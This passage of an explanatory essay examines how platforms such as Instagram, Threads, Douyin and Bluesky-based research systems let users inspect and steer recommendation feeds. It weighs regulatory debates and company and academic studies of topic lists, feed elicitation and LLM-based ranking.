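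Her strongest point is that a company that profits from a profiled feed has a reason to make the alternative awkward, and can do so while obeying every rule about disclosure. Meta offered a chronological feed for more than three years, but a user's choice of it did not last beyond the next visit. Even a perfectly clear explanation of the ranking would not have made that choice last.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of autonomy. Votta includes freedom from manipulation, meaningful control over personal data and content, and participation in a collective framework that upholds everyone's dignity and rights. A help page can't provide all of these, so her conclusion about disclosure follows almost directly from her definition. Fabbri doesn't claim that disclosure is enough, either. He and Reviglio warned in 2024 that Articles 27 and 38 could fail by being too technical for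 the average user or by producing explanations that users can't act on.

Whether user control can work within the present business model remains in dispute, and the Dutch case supports both sides. Fabbri can cite the result, while Votta can point out that it took a lawsuit, two judgments, a suspension, a doubled penalty ceiling and months of checking to secure one setting in one country. Uptake figures would not settle the dispute. If few people switched, Fabbri could reply that they had exercised their choice by staying, and Votta could reply that they had stayed because of the default and years of habit.

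Söderlund and colleagues place most of their hope in transparency towards those with the power to oversee a platform, rather than towards its users. They find the law's most progressive changes there, such as the duty to assess risks to society. A single user can't observe effects that appear only across millions of feeds. The Commission's February findings on TikTok illustrate the advantage of oversight, since they drew on internal data and documents that no explanation panel would contain. But Söderlund and colleagues stress that this kind of transparency depends on how well the overseers do their work. It also doesn't give individual users any controls.

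### The United States and China

In the United States, a recent lawsuit led to much larger changes than the Dutch case, though of a different kind. In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states that had sued over addictive features. Joop's *Meta betaalt miljarden vanwege verslavende functies Instagram en Facebook*, citing The New York Times, reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and has agreed to end endless scrolling and introduce a two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement applies only to Meta, and its reported terms limit how long people scroll without letting them choose how Meta ranks the posts they see.

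China has regulated the ranking more directly. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms centre on tags, labels for the interests a platform has inferred about a user. Reviglio and Fabbri explain that platforms let people select or deselect these tags. On Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, a category such as "food delicacies" divides into narrower ones, including traditional snacks and buying ingredients. Users can also set how interested they are in each, which changes its weight in the recommendations.

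In principle, Douyin's tags combine an explanation with a control. A tag shows the user something the system has inferred about them, and they can disagree by deselecting it. This would help someone who wants to keep recipes in their feed but remove parking complaints, which Europe's choice between a profiled and a non-profiled feed does not let them do. Reviglio and Fabbri describe Douyin's options but did not test whether changing a tag changes the feed. The tags could also be incomplete, since a system that has learned thousands of patterns in someone's behaviour may show them only the few that are easy to name.

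## Profiles users can edit and feeds they can instruct, 2025 to 2026

Instagram now has a feature similar to Douyin's tags, called "Your Algorithm", which shows users the interests the system has inferred about them and lets them correct the list on the same screen. If it lists "parking disputes" as an interest, the user can remove that entry, so the explanation is also the control. Tintarev and Masthoff called this scrutability in 2007. Facebook's 2019 menu put controls such as "Unfollow" beside its reasons, but unfollowing a friend does not correct a mistaken reason.

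Instagram began testing the feature in October 2025, according to Social Media Today, and launched it on 10 December for Reels, its short videos. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has since updated twice, describes the steps:

1. The user opens Reels or Explore, the page of suggested posts, and taps an icon of two lines with hearts.
2. The app shows an AI-written summary of the topics behind the user's recommendations.
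3. The user marks topics to see more or less of, or types in new ones.
4. The recommendations change. Posts that Instagram recommends because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to change the setting.

Instagram extended the feature to Explore on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June. One list covers Reels, Explore and the main feed, but to change their main feed, people still had to find the icon in Reels or Explore. Later that month Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, showed prototypes that would let users open the list by pulling down in the feed. *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in the most popular comments on his post, users asked instead for posts from the people they follow, which a list of topics can't provide. Mosseri has said that users will eventually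 be able to prioritise people, moods and "vibes" as well, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Instagram is set to launch ‘your algorithm ‘feature* (2026).

Meta does not mention "Your Algorithm" in its explanation of Instagram's feed recommendations. It updated that page on 29 June, almost three weeks after the feature reached the main feed, but the page still lists only the older controls, such as "Not interested".

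On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed adjusts for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the feature for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Three days suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series but is short for someone trying to give up gambling. Engadget's *Instagram will let you control which topics its algorithm recommends* notes that TikTok had topic controls before Instagram did.

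### What happens after an edit

In October 2026, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta described the system behind Instagram's list in *CLEAR*. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests. Software then searches the user's history for evidence of each one and keeps those with at least three supporting events. An interest that the user types in needs no such evidence, and the system stores it separately so that later guesses can't overwrite it.

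When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 per cent reflected things they had watched without being interested, and 29 per cent reflected passing interests. A system that treats watching as a preference can be expected to make these mistakes, and the list gives users a chance to correct them.

The three-event rule made the profiles more precise but less complete. They contained only 28.7 per cent of the interests in a fuller reference profile written by an AI model, down from 46.2 per cent without the rule. In a separate test, the software could match only 54 per cent of the events in users' histories to any interest it had kept. Guo and colleagues say that the list does not show everything the recommender has learned. It could therefore omit the reason for a particular post even if every entry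 were true.

Meta tested whether added interests affect recommendations by randomly assigning Instagram users to groups and switching off the parts of the system that act on these interests, one after another. It measured how often a newly added interest led to at least one matching video the same day.

| Part switched off | Fall in new interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Extra ranking points for matching videos | 8.7 percentage points |
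| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 percentage points |
| A dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 percentage points |
| All of these | 33.5 percentage points |

In ordinary use, the average user got a matching video on the same day for 79.6 per cent of new interests. Subtracting 33.5 points suggests that about 46 per cent would have had one anyway, but this estimate is rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition. For about one new interest in three, then, the user got a matching video only because of the request. This is good evidence that adding a topic is not a placebo control, although a single matching video is an undemanding test of success.

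The experiment only partly settles whether the ranking uses the interests on the list. It shows that the system uses interests people add. It did not switch off the interests the system had inferred, so it can't show how much those interests explain the feed a user already has.

The evidence on removing topics is more limited. Meta compared its existing filter for removed interests with the same filter plus a step that pushes similar posts down the ranking. The extra step reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8 per cent on the same day and by 24 per cent over 28 days. Guo and colleagues do not report the shares. If half of removed interests had reappeared on the same day under the old filter, the extra step would have reduced that to about 44 per cent. Because both versions included the filter, the comparison also doesn't measure how much better removing a topic works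 than doing nothing.

All these results come from the company that built the feature, and no one outside the company seems to have published an audit. An auditor could use copied accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok, and remove a topic from only one copy's list.

### Wishes that are not topics

Even a list that worked perfectly would cover only wishes that people can express as topics. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) explored this limit in *Pilot*, using a system they built for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. In their first study, seven people built feeds in sessions of about an hour by choosing sources, filtering by keyword or author, and giving posts more or less weight. One participant wanted less political content but could not find keywords that captured it, so they settled for lowering the priority of certain authors.

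Ten people took part in the second study, which compared three sets of controls in sessions of about 75 minutes:

- The simple set had buttons on each post, such as "rarely show".
- The middle set added keyword and author filters, a visible list of the user's rules, and a box for typed requests, which a language model turned into proposed rules.
- The full set added matching by meaning, adjustable weights, topics that users could tap inside a post, an explanation for each post, and figures on what each rule had done.

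Everyone began with the simple set. Half then used the middle set before the full one, and the others did the reverse. The ranking method and the initial sources stayed the same.

With the simple set, eight of the ten participants reacted to at least one post for a reason other than its topic. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they could not read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Another distrusted a source. A third wanted opinion pieces, but a search for "opinion" would miss most of them because they seldom contain the word.

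The middle set let participants state their reasons, but its filters mostly matched literal words. One participant who wanted new papers in one area of physics realised that the papers would not contain the phrase "quantum physics". Participants could see the rules they had written but not their effects on the feed, so they had to keep scrolling and guess whether a filter was catching too much or too little.

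The full set helped with both problems. One participant excluded a dietary term and emptied their feed, then switched the same rule to match by meaning and got the feed back. Another noticed that a filter had matched nothing, and said that people who can't see this start adding more filters. Nine of the ten participants agreed that they trusted the system's interpretation of their wishes with the full set, compared with eight for the simple set and six for the middle one.

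More controls did not always require more effort. Four participants found a less capable set more demanding, mainly because they had to correct mistakes. But five said the full set interfered with reading, while one said this of the simple set.

None of the three sets let people ask for a certain mix of posts. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted the algorithm to ignore them about 10 per cent of the time. A rule about individual posts can't specify a mix, because whether a post adds variety depends on the posts around it.

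Goyal and colleagues also describe "preference debt", the work of cleaning up rules that no longer match what a person wants. One participant expected to spoil their own feed with quick reactions and to return every couple of days to fix it. An editable profile that stores everything could also need regular maintenance.

The study had ten participants, two of whom had also been in the first study, so the counts can only suggest patterns. Most worked or studied in science and technology, and may be more comfortable with filters and weights than other users. The study examined what people could express and check, but did not measure whether their feeds improved.

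### Interviewing the user

People may also struggle to say what they want because they haven't worked it out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to help by having a language model interview users. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then what the posts should be like, including their tone. It turns the answers into a detailed description, which a language model uses to choose and rank posts.

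The researchers tested this on 400 Americans who regularly used Twitter/X. Each first wrote a plain description of a feed they would like. Half then did the interview. The others read instructions to consider the same matters, such as purpose, topics and things to avoid, and then wrote a second description. The researchers needed this second group because people might improve their descriptions just by writing them again.

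Everyone then saw two feeds of Bluesky posts side by side, in random order, one from each of their descriptions.

| Which feed people preferred | Interview group | Written-instructions group |
|---|---|---|
| The feed from their second description | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| The feed from their plain description | 29% | 28% |

The difference between the groups was modest but statistically significant. People in the interview group also liked 56 per cent of the posts in their interview feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in their plain feed. The written instructions produced no significant improvement in either measure.

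The interviewer often asked about something the person had left out. When one participant asked for news of "my community", the interviewer asked where that was. Another named two sports teams, then told the interviewer that updates had to be factual. That participant preferred the resulting feed because the other one was full of opinions.

The interview made the feed worse for others. Some found their new feed repetitive, and one got posts with no apparent connection to *Star Wars*, which they had asked for in both descriptions. The system chose from at most 20,000 posts, so a very precise description could rule out most of the good ones. Participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would still like these feeds a month later.

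### Fewer angry posts about parking

Suppose a user wants fewer angry posts about parking charges but still wants to know when the charges change. The neighbour's complaint should move down the feed, and a calm notice from the council should stay where it is. "Parking" describes both posts, so the word can't distinguish them. Nobody has tested this request, so the table gives its likely result in each design.

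| Design | What the user could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's topic list | Ask for less "parking" | The council's notice becomes less likely to appear too |
| "Dear Algo" on Threads | Post the whole request | It might work for three days, and the neighbour can read it |
| Pilot's simple set | Press "rarely show" on the complaint | The system has to guess whether the problem is parking, the neighbour or the anger |
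| Pilot's middle set | Exclude the word "furious" | Rants that don't use the word get through |
| Pilot's full set | Exclude "parking complaints" by meaning | The notice might survive, and the user can check what the rule hid |
| Feed elicitation | Answer a question about tone | A language model marks down angry posts and keeps factual ones |

The user could also type the whole request into Instagram's list. But Meta's paper describes matching videos to interests by topic, and Mosseri has presented moods as a later addition, so the word "angry" may have little effect.

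Elicitation fits this request best because a language model compares each post with a full description. But that took several minutes per feed in the study, which is far too slow for an app. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a faster system that Meta tested on one of its platforms. A smaller language model scores a batch of posts against the user's stated wishes in about a third of a second. The system then blends this score with the usual prediction of engagement:

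final score = α × (match with stated wishes) + (1 − α) × (predicted engagement)

The company sets α, which determines how much the stated wishes count. This invented example reuses the engagement scores for the complaint and the photo from earlier sections.

| Post | Match with wishes | Predicted engagement | Final score, α = 0.1 | Final score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry parking complaint | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
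| Council's notice | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| Cousin's photo | 0 | 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.245 |

The complaint still comes first when α is 0.1, even though the system has interpreted the request correctly, but it comes last when α is 0.3. Meta's system also removes any post whose match falls below a cut-off, so a strict enough cut-off would hide the complaint whatever the value of α. A user who saw only the request box would not know α or the cut-off.

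Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. The test did not include typed requests. People giving feedback on a post could choose fixed options, such as "spam", or options that a language model had written about that post's subject or style. They chose the model-written options 76 per cent of the time.

Some users got the new options without the new ranking. They clicked more but did not dismiss or dislike significantly fewer posts, so for them the options were close to a placebo control. Among users who also got the new ranking, dismissals fell by 1.7 per cent and dislikes by 2.7 per cent. These average effects are small, but most of the users had probably given little feedback, and the effect on those who used the options often may have been larger.

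### Using the tools, and watching anyway

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few people volunteer feedback and that everyone else mostly gets the ordinary ranking. Social Media Today made a similar prediction about Instagram's list, writing that most users just want to log on and start scrolling. Meta's published results do not show whether that prediction was right. Guo and colleagues report that 82.6 per cent of eligible users who had added an interest got at least 5 per cent of their recommendations from added interests, but they do not report how many users had added one.

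A small field study suggests that people may state a wish once and then forget it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) had 15 people use a browser extension on YouTube Shorts for ten days. All could ask to see more of something or to avoid it. Eight had the full system, which prompted them as they scrolled, for example by asking whether a video matched a request. The other seven had to open a separate page on their own initiative.

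Both groups made similar numbers of requests, but people with the prompts averaged 11.5 refinements each. The seven without prompts made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Opening a list once is therefore a poor measure of use, and Instagram's plan to bring its list into the feed makes sense. But the participants were university volunteers who knew they were in a study, and prompts might annoy people who never asked for them.

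The full version of Compass was also designed to keep people's viewing habits from overriding their requests. It simulated viewing and other behaviour in the background to steer YouTube's recommendations, and inserted and removed videos itself. Videos that people had asked to see made up 49 per cent of their feeds, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. The researchers found no significant difference for things people had asked to avoid. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real effect, but the result is discouraging for anyone who mainly wants to avoid a topic.

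On Instagram, the interests users state can differ from what they spend time watching. Users who had added interests liked 11.55 per cent of the videos that matched those interests and 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. If the ranking gives more weight to viewing time than to likes, it could therefore show fewer of the videos people asked for.

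Instagram's system partly protects against this by keeping a request in force until the user changes it and by looking for new matching videos when the topic becomes rare. An earlier version stopped this search once a request reached a certain age. When Meta replaced the age limit with a more flexible rule, the share of active interests for which users watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.3 per cent. A request can therefore remain on the list while its effect on the feed weakens.

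These figures are about topics people wanted to see. A harder case is someone who removes betting from their list but then watches every betting video that still appears. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found that watching such videos again sometimes undid the effect of "Not interested". Meta's experiment on removed interests did not separate people who kept watching from those who stopped, so it can't show whether removing an interest or continuing to watch has more influence on Instagram.
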